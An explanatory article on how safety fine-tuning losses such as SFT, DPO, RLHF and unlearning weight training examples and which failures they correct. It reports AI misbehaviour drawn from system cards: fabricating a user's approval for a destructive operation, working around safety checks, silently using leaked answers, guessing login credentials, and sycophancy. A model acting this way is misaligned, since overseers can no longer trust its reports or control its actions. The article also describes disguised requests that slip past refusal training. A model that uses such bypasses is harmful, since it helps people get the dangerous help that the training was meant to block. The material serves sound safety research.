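# Which misbehaviours safety fine-tuning corrects under each training loss

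## How a training loss decides which failures change the model

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training in which developers try to remove harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to build a bomb or misreporting the work the model has done. They use a loss, which is a formula that assigns a number to the model's behaviour on a training example. The number is larger when the behaviour is further from what the developers want, and training changes the model's parameters to reduce it. This corrects a misbehaviour only if the changes that lower the loss on the training data also make that misbehaviour less likely. Common losses differ in how strongly they act against each misbehaviour, so two developers who start with the same model and the same list of unwanted behaviours can end up correcting different ones.

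### Tokens, logits and one gradient step

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities π by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Long responses therefore have small probabilities even when every token is likely. A response of a hundred tokens has probability 0.37 if each token has probability 0.99, and less than 0.00003 if each has probability 0.9. The policy is the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

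The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increases. A gradient step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) works through the smallest case, a one-token response under cross-entropy, the standard loss for imitation. If π is the model's distribution and p is the target distribution, the gradient with respect to the logits is π − p. When the target is a single token, the step lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. It raises the target's logit in proportion to one minus the target's probability, so the logit barely changes if the target is already nearly certain.

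A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt also changes its answers to others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits one training example's effect on a second example into three factors: the gap between prediction and label on the first, the similarity of the two as measured by the model's gradients, and a normalising factor that depends on the current prediction for the second. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, and barely changed the prediction for a 0. Training a model to refuse one request will likewise make it more likely to refuse similar requests, including some it should answer.

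### Where safety fine-tuning sits

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. The first, pre-training on a very large body of text, produces a base model, which only continues text. According to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a base model reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity. The second stage, instruction tuning, teaches the model to do what a prompt asks. Because instruction tuning does not restrict what the prompt may ask for, a third stage, safety fine-tuning, is needed.

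In Jain and colleagues' examples, the third stage should teach the model to refuse "design a bomb" but answer "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs", so the model can't rely on the verb or the object alone. Training on one prompt also affects responses to similar prompts, which is why developers mix ordinary requests into safety data.

Real pipelines are more complicated than three stages in a row. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training (everything after pre-training) and testing until the model meets their specification. The developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, then training on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Safety material can also enter much earlier. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers ended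 pre-training with 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, then trained both versions the same way. Later training that wasn't about safety, first on general preference data and in another case with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, weakened the refusals that supervised fine-tuning had taught, but less so in the models that had seen the safety text.

### What each loss takes as data

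Four kinds of loss matter here, and they need different things from whoever prepares the data.

| Loss | Data | Push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | Prompts with good responses | Raises the probability of the given response |
| Unlikelihood loss | Prompts with bad responses or marked bad tokens | Lowers the probability of the given tokens |
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | Prompts with two responses and a label for the better one | Raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one |
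| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | Prompts, responses sampled from the policy, and a reward for each | Reinforces samples with high rewards |

DPO measures how much training has raised or lowered each response's probability relative to a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. In RLHF, the rewards come from a separate reward model, which developers first train on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Some losses are mixtures, such as the unlearning loss that Jain and colleagues studied, which takes the cross-entropy on a good response and subtracts a multiple of the cross-entropy on a bad one.

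The data set used for safety fine-tuning may be quite small. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, compares SFT with a preference loss on 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety data set. Jain and colleagues point out that safety data are often far less diverse than pre-training data, and generally in English even when the model handles many languages.

None of these data types records how harmful a response is. A preference label records which of two responses is better, but not by how much. The label is the same whether a polite reply is preferred to a slightly curt one or a refusal is preferred to a working bomb recipe. A reward is a number, but it is the reward model's estimate of what raters would prefer, so it also misses whatever the raters overlooked.

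### A model that already refuses 99 times in 100

Ren lists the main ways fine-tuning methods differ: where the examples come from, how each example's "equivalent learning rate" changes during training, whether that rate can be negative, and whether it varies by token. The equivalent learning rate is the same idea as an example weight, the factor by which a loss scales one example's effect on the model. This weight depends on how the model currently handles the example. When the model comes to handle the example well by the loss's measure, the weight falls towards zero, which is called saturation. Each loss has its own formula for the weight, but cross-entropy is enough to show saturation.

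In this example, a model refuses a certain dangerous request 99 times in 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that its reply is a single choice between refusing and complying, that the two logits are the only parameters, and that training takes one step towards refusal with a learning rate of 1.

| Chance of complying before | Gap from target | Chance of complying after |
| --- | --- | --- |
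| 99% | 0.99 | 93% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.98% |

Halving a model's chance of complying with a harmful request takes little more than one training step when the chance starts at 50%, but about fifty steps when it starts at 1%. Yet a model that complies 1% of the time will comply ten thousand times if it receives the request a million times.

Saturation is mostly useful, since it leaves the training to examples that still need it. Ren trained a small network on artificial three-class data and followed individual points. Easy points went straight to their labels. A hard point, of the kind whose label disagreed with its surroundings, first drifted towards the class of its neighbours and turned towards its own label only later, once the neighbours' gaps had shrunk and their push had faded. The unusual example got its way because the ordinary ones had saturated. (In this case the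 unusual label was arguably wrong, so the same mechanism will also help a model to memorise errors.)

A refusal rate of 99 in 100 could describe a model that complies 1% of the time on every dangerous prompt, or one that always refuses 99 prompts and always complies with the hundredth. In the first case, every example is close to saturated. In the second, the one bad prompt has nearly its full weight, and three steps in the toy calculation would reduce compliance on it from 99% to 35%, if the training set contains that prompt or a similar one.

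Measured refusal rates seem closer to the uneven case. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two names for one set of model weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model handled 99.53% of harmful requests without assisting the harm on the company's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, and 94.67% through the programming interface without those instructions. For child safety requests, the rate without the instructions was 99.90%. Most of the shortfall against the company's previous model came from requests about illegal substances.

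SFT compares the policy with one particular text, whereas a refusal rate counts refusals in any wording. If a model always refuses but phrases its refusals differently from the training example, SFT still pushes it to change the phrasing. Jain and colleagues remark that tuned models refuse in a few stock phrases, which probably keeps this effect small.

### Four properties of a failure

Discussions of "bad" behaviour often conflate four properties of a failure: how often the policy commits it, how much harm it does, how easily a rater or reward model detects it, and whether the training data contain it. These properties can vary independently.

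A failure is rare if the policy seldom produces it when sampled, and entrenched if the policy produces it almost every time on the relevant prompts. An egregious failure is a response that is obviously much worse than the right one. A subtle failure is only slightly worse, or is bad in a way that raters and reward models often fail to detect.

While monitoring its own internal use, Anthropic found a failure that was both egregious and rare. A destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated a quotation from the user granting it. Anyone comparing the quotation with the conversation would catch this, but the wider class of behaviour, working around safety checks, appeared in less than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of test sessions, and its main behavioural audit ran about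 4,100.

The same model did much worse on a less visible failure. Anthropic gave it coding tasks whose solution had leaked into the files it was working on, and 70.1% of the time it used a leaked answer without telling the user. The code may be good, so a rater who checks only the code has no reason to mark it down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a similar contrast. Circumvention attempts were again below 0.01% of completions, but in "a surprising number of cases" the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

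How severe a failure is may also not match how easy it is to detect, even within one reply. Many of the flagged answers about illegal substances began with a refusal but then gave related practical detail. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and many of these replies discouraged drug use. Raters could therefore reasonably disagree about whether they were failures, which limits how reliable the labels can be.

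Training data can contain a failure and reward it, as happened with login guessing in the Fable 5.1 model. Some of the model's reinforcement learning tasks opened on a login screen for which the prompt gave no valid credentials, and runs that guessed a common password earned reward. In a later test with login screens, the model tried to guess credentials in 100% of runs. The frequency of this failure also depends heavily on the prompts. Across the full mix of training tasks, a classifier built to flag only clear-cut cases marked credential misuse in 0.43% of episodes.

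A failure can become more common even when the training data seem unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through its training stages. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which means siding with the user for the sake of agreement, more than doubled during DPO, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

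Three of the four properties affect the gradient directly. Frequency affects it through the policy's probabilities and, in RLHF, also through which responses the policy samples. Detectability affects it through the labels and rewards. The contents of the data determine which examples contribute to the gradient, and failures absent from the data can change only by spillover from training on other examples. Severity affects the gradient only if people act on it, for instance by collecting more examples of the worst failures or by training the reward model to score them far lower.

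Over a whole training run, the change in a failure is roughly a sum over all the examples that affect it. Each example contributes its weight times its similarity to the failure, and the label or reward sets the sign. For each loss, we need to work out which failures accumulate a large enough total to change, and which stop changing because of saturation while the model is still doing harm.

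## What weight each loss gives an example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one and a bad one, such as a refusal and a working bomb recipe. Let p be the probability of the bad response, and let s be its logit minus the good response's logit. Then p = σ(s), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) is the sigmoid function, so s fully determines the policy on this prompt. The simplest form of the example weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to s, which measures how strongly the loss pushes the policy away from the bad response.

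### Deriving the weights

The derivations use only two facts. As s increases, log p rises at the rate 1 − p, and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p.

The good response has probability 1 − p, so SFT on it minimises −log(1 − p). The derivative of this loss is p, which is the weight the example gets. The unlikelihood loss on the bad response is also −log(1 − p), by definition, so it gives the same weight.

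Gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method, increases the cross-entropy on the bad response, −log p. This is the same as minimising log p, whose derivative with respect to the logit is 1 − p, so the push gets stronger as the bad response becomes less likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the push also never ends, because log p has no lower bound. Negative preference optimization, one of the methods they study, adds a factor that shrinks once the response is much less likely than it was under the reference model.

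DPO minimises −log σ(βm), where m is the margin and β is a constant that developers choose, often around 0.1. With two responses, the margin is the amount by which s has fallen since training began. The weight is βσ(−βm), which does not contain the probability p. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so m is 0 and the weight is β/2.

RLHF maximises the expected reward. If the good response earns R more than the bad one, the expected reward is the good response's reward minus pR. It falls at the rate p(1 − p)R as s increases, so the weight is p(1 − p)R. Two samples from the policy show where the factor p(1 − p) comes from. The chance that one is good and the other bad is 2p(1 − p), and two identical responses give no information about which is better. (GRPO, which compares a whole group of samples, has a similar factor.)

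| Probability p of the bad response | SFT or unlikelihood | Gradient ascent | DPO at the start, β = 0.1 | RLHF, reward gap 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

SFT and unlikelihood give little weight to rare failures. Under both losses, a prompt on which the policy fails 999 times in 1,000 gets 999 times the weight of one on which it fails once in 1,000. RLHF gives little weight to rare failures, because the policy hardly ever samples the bad response, and to entrenched ones, because it hardly ever samples the good one. A larger reward gap can make up for this, but it would have to be about 250 times as large at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.5.

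DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so a pair that shows a rare failure counts as much as one that shows an entrenched failure, provided both are in the data. Collecting the rare pair may be harder, because a developer who samples bad responses from the policy will find one with probability 0.001 about once in a thousand attempts.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) checked part of the formula by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four values of β, the largest 20 times the smallest. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%, consistent with the predicted factor of β/2.

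DPO's starting weight is independent of p because of the reference model. Without a reference model, the margin would be log((1 − p)/p), and with β = 1 the DPO loss would be −log(1 − p), which is the SFT loss. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, has no reference model, so it gives more weight to pairs where the policy currently favours the bad response. It also divides log-probabilities by response length and subtracts a target margin.

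### How quickly each loss removes a failure

When s falls by a small amount, p falls by p(1 − p) times that amount, so a rare failure changes slowly even if s falls at a constant rate. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) calculate that p falls at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p) under SFT and to βσ(−βm)p(1 − p) under DPO.

For a rare failure, this is roughly the difference between a failure rate p that falls in proportion to p² and one that falls in proportion to p. When it falls in proportion to p², each halving takes twice as long as the one before. In the earlier toy model of a refusal, SFT took about 50 steps to halve a failure rate of 1%, then another 100 for the next halving and 200 for the one after that. When the rate falls in proportion to p, every halving takes equally long.

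The next table shows the same toy model under each loss. In this model, training is continuous and the reference model for DPO is the starting policy.

| Loss | Steps from 99.9% to 50% | Steps from 1% to 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT or unlikelihood | 4 | 450 |
| Gradient ascent | 500 | 1 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 84 | 25 |
| RLHF, reward gap 1 | 510 | 450 |

Developers choose a separate learning rate for each loss, so it is more useful to compare results within a row than between rows. SFT needs about a hundred times as much training to correct the rare failure as to correct the entrenched one, while DPO corrects the rare failure faster than the entrenched one.

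DPO's advantage on rare failures depends on β. Once the margin is large, σ(−βm) shrinks in proportion to p^β, so p falls at a rate proportional to p^(1+β). This is close to p when β = 0.1, but when β = 1 it is p², which is no better than SFT. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues prove their result only while p stays above some fixed level.

They offer two pieces of evidence that the difference matters in real models, both from training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The first is that gradients under DPO were 10 to 20 times as large as under SFT. This is weak evidence about how fast the bad response disappears, because training code usually averages SFT's loss over tokens but sums DPO's log-probabilities over the whole response, which alone could produce a difference this large.

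The other, more convincing experiment multiplied the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a factor γ. With γ = 0, the loss keeps its sigmoid weight but no longer directly lowers the rejected response's probability. The model trained this way gave the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one on 66% of held-out problems, compared with about 99% for γ = 0.25. On GSM8K, an easier set of problems, the figures were closer, at 95% and 100%.

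### More than two responses

SFT and unlikelihood have the same weight above only because, with two possible responses, lowering the probability of one is the same as raising the probability of the other. A real policy has many possible responses. For example, it might give a harmful answer 1% of the time, the exact refusal in the training data 20% of the time, and refusals in other wordings 79% of the time.

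One step of SFT at a learning rate of 1 raises the logit of the training refusal by 0.80. It lowers the logit of the other refusals by 0.79 and the logit of the harmful answer by only 0.01. Almost all of the update changes how the refusal is worded. The probability of the harmful answer rises slightly, to 1.2%, because it gains some of the probability that the other refusals lose. A second step brings it back to about 1%.

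The unlikelihood loss also lowers the harmful answer's logit by 0.01. It raises the other two logits in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.002 and 0.008, and the harmful answer falls to 0.98%. So both losses lower the harmful logit by the same amount, but SFT also makes a large change unrelated to the failure. The example exaggerates this, because different refusals share parameters in a real model, and making one wording more likely usually makes the others more likely too.

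The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of a bad response without specifying a replacement. Most of the freed probability goes to the responses the policy was already most likely to produce (the squeezing effect), and these may also be bad.

DPO depends only on the ratio of two responses' probabilities, which is a function of the difference between their logits. It therefore raises the good response's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, with weight βσ(−βm) regardless of how many other responses there are. But the good response no longer necessarily gains probability when the margin grows, because a third response may gain it instead.

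### How far each preference loss pushes

DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. For a single pair, Xu and colleagues show that the margin grows without limit, roughly as (1/β) log(β²t) after training time t. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) had earlier explained the cause in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every label on a pair favours the same response, the reward difference that best fits the labels is infinite. The optimal policy then never gives the rejected response, however strongly developers penalise moving away from the reference model.

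This can happen even when raters disagree, because a response that 80% of raters prefer may still win every comparison in a small sample. Developers want the model to give a bomb recipe a probability of zero, but doing the same to a slightly curt reply is overfitting.

Kruzhilov models the point at which training stops in practice with a tolerance. Once a pair's weight falls below it, noise and the limited length of training make the pair's push negligible. Suppose the tolerance is 0.025. SFT then reduces any failure that starts above p = 2.5% to that level and does nothing about rarer ones. DPO with β = 0.1 stops when the odds of the bad response against the good one have fallen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, whatever those odds were at the start. This takes a failure from 99.9% to 1.7%, and a failure from 1% to about one in six million.

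With plain gradient descent, Kruzhilov's model moved furthest from the reference model at β = 0.002, less far at 0.01, and hardly at all at 0.0005, although practitioners usually expect a smaller β to let the policy move further. The tolerance also explains why the model hardly moved at 0.0005, since even the starting weight was below the fitted tolerance of about 0.0006.

#### IPO and its finite target

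Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep the margin m from growing endlessly. Its loss is (m − 1/(2τ))², where the constant τ sets how close the policy stays to the reference model. The weight is 2(1/(2τ) − m), which falls linearly as m grows, reaches zero at the target margin 1/(2τ), and becomes negative beyond it.

A fixed target is a problem when the model strongly favours the bad response before fine-tuning. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the bad response, if the reference model favoured it by more than the target margin. With τ = 0.1 the target margin is 5, which reduces the odds of the bad response by a factor of about 148. A failure that starts at 99.9% therefore ends at 87%, where the loss has no gradient to reduce it further.

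#### KTO and the examples that look too hard

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. The weight on a response's log-probability is βσ(x)(1 − σ(x)), where x = β(r − z₀), r is the rise in the response's log-probability relative to the reference model, and z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. The weight peaks at β/4 when training begins and falls towards zero as the response moves far in either the right or the wrong direction.

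KTO and DPO therefore differ most on examples that training has made worse. Training on many helpful answers might make the policy more willing to comply with dangerous requests. If this pushes βm to −3 on a safety pair, DPO gives the pair 95% of its maximum weight. In the equivalent case, where x is three units in the wrong direction, KTO gives a response less than a fifth of its maximum weight.

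Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a useful filter, because an example that is hard to fit may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that it could also filter out difficult examples that the model needs. When they replaced KTO's curve with a log-sigmoid like DPO's, the model scored 11.0 points lower on GSM8K and 9.4 lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. These benchmarks measure general ability, so the filter may still be harmful when the difficult examples are rare safety failures.

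#### Noisy labels and the measured margins

Wrong labels push a pair in the opposite direction. If a fraction ε of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, Xu and colleagues calculate that DPO's margin settles at (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε), where the pushes from right and wrong labels balance. IPO's margin settles at (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), below its usual target. When raters can barely tell two responses apart, ε may be close to a half. With β = 0.1, DPO reduces the odds of the bad response by a factor of about six trillion if 5% of the labels are wrong, but only about seven if 45% are wrong. A subtle failure may thus survive DPO because of its labels, even though it starts with the same weight as any other failure.

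The experiments broadly support these predictions. With β = 0.1, τ = 0.1 and clean labels, the DPO margin on Qwen3-8B reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while the IPO margin stayed near its target of 5. Across seven models from five families, DPO margins ended between 204 and 1,540 and IPO margins between 0.5 and 7.2. In shorter runs, flipping 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels lowered the final DPO margin from 1,041 to 114, 97 and 64 respectively.

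The exact numbers fit less well. For those three noise levels, the formula predicts margins of 29, 22 and 14. Xu and colleagues replace β with a fitted value 4.4 times smaller, which gives 130, 97 and 61. A single fitted value works for all three, which is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over to other data. On 60,000 preference pairs, with a version of SimPO that assumes some label noise, the margins were roughly 20 to 35 times the prediction.

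The very large margin with clean labels is also hard to explain if each pair is treated in isolation. At a margin of 1,540 and β = 0.1, a pair's DPO weight is about 10⁻⁶⁸, so the pair's own gradient can't have produced that margin. Much of it probably came from training on other pairs and from the optimiser, which enlarges small gradients.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the two-response simplification matters by training with 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt. DPO margins grew throughout training in every case. A logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line for 4 and 16 responses but worse for 8, and each run had only six measurements. They also concede that the margin is a poor guide to performance, since its correlation with accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was about 0.13. Their data all come from mathematics, code and general preferences, so none of these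 experiments measures how often a model gives harmful answers.

One result suggests that saturation leaves pairs undertrained. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained using DPO with a frozen reference model ranked 50% of pairs correctly. When Xu and colleagues instead replaced the reference model with the current policy every 200 steps, it ranked 73% correctly. Each replacement resets every margin to zero and returns every pair to its starting weight of β/2. It also lets the policy move further from the original model, so the restored weights may not account for the whole gain.

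### When examples share parameters

Every training pair changes the same parameters, so a pair's margin depends on the other pairs too. In Xu and colleagues' equation for DPO, the margin of pair j grows at the rate

(β/N) Σᵢ σ(−βmᵢ) (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where N is the number of pairs and vᵢ is the gradient of pair i's margin. The product vⱼ · vᵢ measures the similarity between two pairs, like the similarity factor in Ren's analysis of a single training step.

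As the easy pairs saturate, they contribute less to this sum, and the gradient comes mostly from the hard ones. If a hard pair and an easy pair have negative similarity, training on the hard one reduces the easy one's margin. Because the easy pair is saturated, its own gradient does little to offset this until much of the margin is gone. A model could therefore partly unlearn an easy refusal while it learns a difficult one.

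Xu and colleagues looked for such collapses in 50 hard training pairs during runs on 11,600 mathematics problems. They counted a collapse whenever a margin rose above 100 and then fell back below it. With the rejected term multiplied by γ = 0.75, 42 of the 50 pairs collapsed. The theory does not predict when collapses happen. In theory, a higher γ makes the gradient concentrate faster, yet there were 47 collapses at γ = 0.25, 9 at γ = 0.5, 45 at γ = 0.7 and 4 at γ = 1, which is standard DPO. Standard DPO ranked between 82% and 98% of the tracked pairs correctly, depending on the random seed.

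We also can't infer the direction of an update from the weight. In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) write the gradient of a preference pair as the product of two factors, a sigmoid weight and the difference between the gradients of the two responses. Two pairs with the same weight can have very different effects if the second factor differs.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO to write code, keeping the preferred responses fixed and changing only the source of the rejected ones. Every pair started with the same weight, β/2, but a 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of test problems when the rejected responses were its own failures and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own failures are often near misses, which share most of their features with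 the correct answer and leave little for DPO to contrast. If the same is true of safety data, a policy's most typical failures may be less useful as rejected responses than they seem. But the experiment measured overall coding ability, while safety fine-tuning is meant to make those particular failures rarer.

A pair's effect on other prompts can change sign during training. Wang and colleagues split DPO's gradient into a part that makes preferred responses more likely and a part that makes rejected ones less likely, both multiplied by the same weight. Using prompts from a different data set, they measured how each part moved the model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. Early on, the first part moved the model towards those responses and the second moved it away, but later the roles reversed.

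### Data, penalties and optimisers

The total push on a failure is also proportional to its share of the training data, and it depends on whether the failures are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on a few. For example, one policy might fail 0.1% of the time on every prompt, while another fails 99.9% of the time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. Under SFT, both get an average weight per prompt of about 0.001. Under RLHF with a reward gap of 1, the first policy still gets about 0.001, but the second gets about 0.000001. RLHF would therefore do very little about the second policy's failure unless developers included many more of the prompts that trigger it.

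RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, equal to a constant λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With two responses, the weight becomes p(1 − p)(R − λm), which reaches zero when the margin m equals R/λ. If λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 eventually reduces the odds of the bad response by a factor of about 22,000, while a gap of 0.1 reduces them by a factor of 2.7. How low the reward model scores a failure therefore affects how much of it remains at the end, as well as how fast it declines. Xu and colleagues derive the same end point, but their equation omits the factor p(1 − p), so it predicts much faster progress on rare and entrenched failures than ordinary gradient descent would make.

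Most developers train with Adam or a variant of it, rather than with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so the updates would be almost the same if all the gradients were a hundred times smaller. This partly reduces the effect of β on DPO's step size, although Kruzhilov still found weak updates under Adam when β was very small. Xu and colleagues show that, for an isolated pair, Adam changes the speed of training but not the final margin.

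Adam makes the absolute sizes of the weights less important. If a data set contains only rare failures, SFT produces small gradients and Adam enlarges them, along with any noise they contain. But Adam cannot correct for differences in weight between examples in the same batch. If one example has a weight of 0.001 and another 0.5, the second still contributes about 500 times as much to the update, assuming their gradients are otherwise similar in size. Training on the rare failures separately would avoid this, but it would also remove the ordinary requests that developers mix in to stop the model from refusing too much.

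## SFT, DPO and unlearning compared on the same unsafe requests

The weight formulas predict that SFT stops correcting a failure once the model mostly avoids it, while DPO and unlearning continue for longer. Testing this requires comparing the losses on the same model and the same unsafe requests. Jain and colleagues did this in an artificial language, where they could decide exactly which requests were unsafe and which kinds the training data left out.

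### Unsafe requests in an artificial language

Each request has two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens. Each task token stands for a rule that replaces every text token with another one, and the model has to apply the two rules in turn. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates the text. It builds each sentence as a tree, randomly expanding symbols into lower ones until only tokens are left.

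Whether a request is safe depends on the combination of task and text, as with "design a bomb" and "design a cycle". Jain and colleagues divided the branches at the third level of the tree into two groups. In the safety data, eight of the ten task tokens are safe and two are unsafe for text from one group, and these numbers are reversed for text from the other. A request is unsafe if both its tasks are unsafe for its text. The model should answer a safe request with the transformed text and an unsafe one with a "null" token in every position, which stands for a refusal.

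The model was a transformer with about three million parameters. Before safety fine-tuning, it had been trained to carry out every request, including unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues then trained copies of it for 10,000 steps with each loss, at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. SFT used only the right answers, while DPO and unlearning also used wrong ones. For an unsafe request, the wrong answer is the transformed text.

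They then tested the models on disguised requests that the safety data did not contain:

- **Mixed tasks:** one task is safe for the text and the other is unsafe.
- **Mixed text:** the text draws on both groups of branches, so the same tasks are safe for one part of it and unsafe for the other.
- **Unfamiliar task:** one task token is absent from the safety data, although the model knows it from earlier training and it does the same thing as a token that is present. This imitates a harmful request in a language that the safety data don't cover.

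The table shows the percentage of output tokens that matched a refusal or a compliant answer.

| Loss | Learning rate | Plain unsafe, refusal | Plain unsafe, compliance | Mixed tasks, compliance | Mixed text, compliance | Unfamiliar task, compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 100.0 | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SFT | 10⁻⁴ | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 100.0 | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
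| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 99.9 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

All six models refused almost all plain unsafe requests and answered safe requests with at least 98.6% accuracy. These two measures alone don't show a meaningful difference between the training losses.

The two columns for plain unsafe requests add up to far more than 100%, so they can't both describe what the model writes on its own. The test probably supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each new one, as training does. If so, the compliance column measures how readily the model continues a harmful answer that has already begun, and the figures for disguised requests also overstate how often the model would comply when writing the whole answer itself. The best measure of a disguise's effect would then be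 the increase in compliance over plain requests. For DPO at the higher learning rate, mixing the tasks raised compliance from 11.8% to 31.5%, and mixing the text raised it to 97.2%.

### A small change that acts on recognised requests

Jain and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's MLP layers, which process each token's internal vector separately. Let W be the weight matrix of one such layer before safety fine-tuning and ΔW the change that fine-tuning made to it. ΔW was small, and it produced large outputs for the internal vectors of unsafe requests but hardly any for those of safe ones. These outputs also pointed in directions that W could barely produce. Fine-tuning had therefore left the old computation mostly intact and added a component that redirects the vectors of requests the model classifies as unsafe.

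After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters inside the model, especially in the later layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT, and further apart at the higher learning rate. The model's output for unsafe requests also became less sensitive to small changes in the input, most of all after DPO and unlearning.

Disguised requests that succeeded mostly bypassed this component. Their internal vectors resembled those of safe requests, and ΔW had little effect on them, so the model processed them as if they were safe. But Jain and colleagues analysed only the disguised requests that succeeded, so some resemblance to safe requests is unsurprising. The stronger evidence is that the resemblance was greater for mixed text and unfamiliar tasks, which nearly always succeeded, than for mixed tasks.

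Under DPO and unlearning, the higher learning rate halved or nearly halved compliance with mixed tasks, but it raised compliance with mixed text and unfamiliar tasks by 2.5 to 6.2 percentage points. Safety fine-tuning also trains the model to carry out safe requests, which probably made it comply more often with harmful requests that it failed to distinguish from safe ones.

The researchers repeated parts of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions in plain English. The chat versions separated the two groups in their later layers. In Llama-2, the difference in weights between the pre-trained and chat versions also pointed mostly in directions that the original weights didn't use. This suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to the artificial language. The Llama results can't be used to rank the losses, because Meta had released only the pre-trained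 and final chat models, and the difference between them includes ordinary instruction tuning.

### Did SFT stop too early?

The versions of DPO and unlearning in this experiment differ slightly from those whose weights we derived earlier. Jain and colleagues' DPO multiplies the change in the preferred response's log-probability by β and the change in the rejected response's by a smaller constant γ. With two possible responses, the weight becomes

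(βp + γ(1 − p)) σ(−u)

where p is the probability of the bad response and u is the margin with β and γ already included. Their unlearning loss adds γ times gradient ascent to SFT, so its weight is p + γ(1 − p). At the higher learning rate, β was 0.1 and γ was 0.01 for DPO, and γ was 0.1 for unlearning.

| Loss | Weight when p = 99.9% | Weight after training has reduced p to 0.1% | Share of the weight left |
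| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| DPO variant | 0.050 | 0.003 | 6% |
| Unlearning | 0.999 | 0.101 | 10% |

This matches the observed ranking. Once the model refuses, SFT's gradient is almost zero, while DPO and unlearning keep making the harmful answer less likely. These experiments used Adam, which scales up small gradients, so the real differences should be smaller than those in the table.

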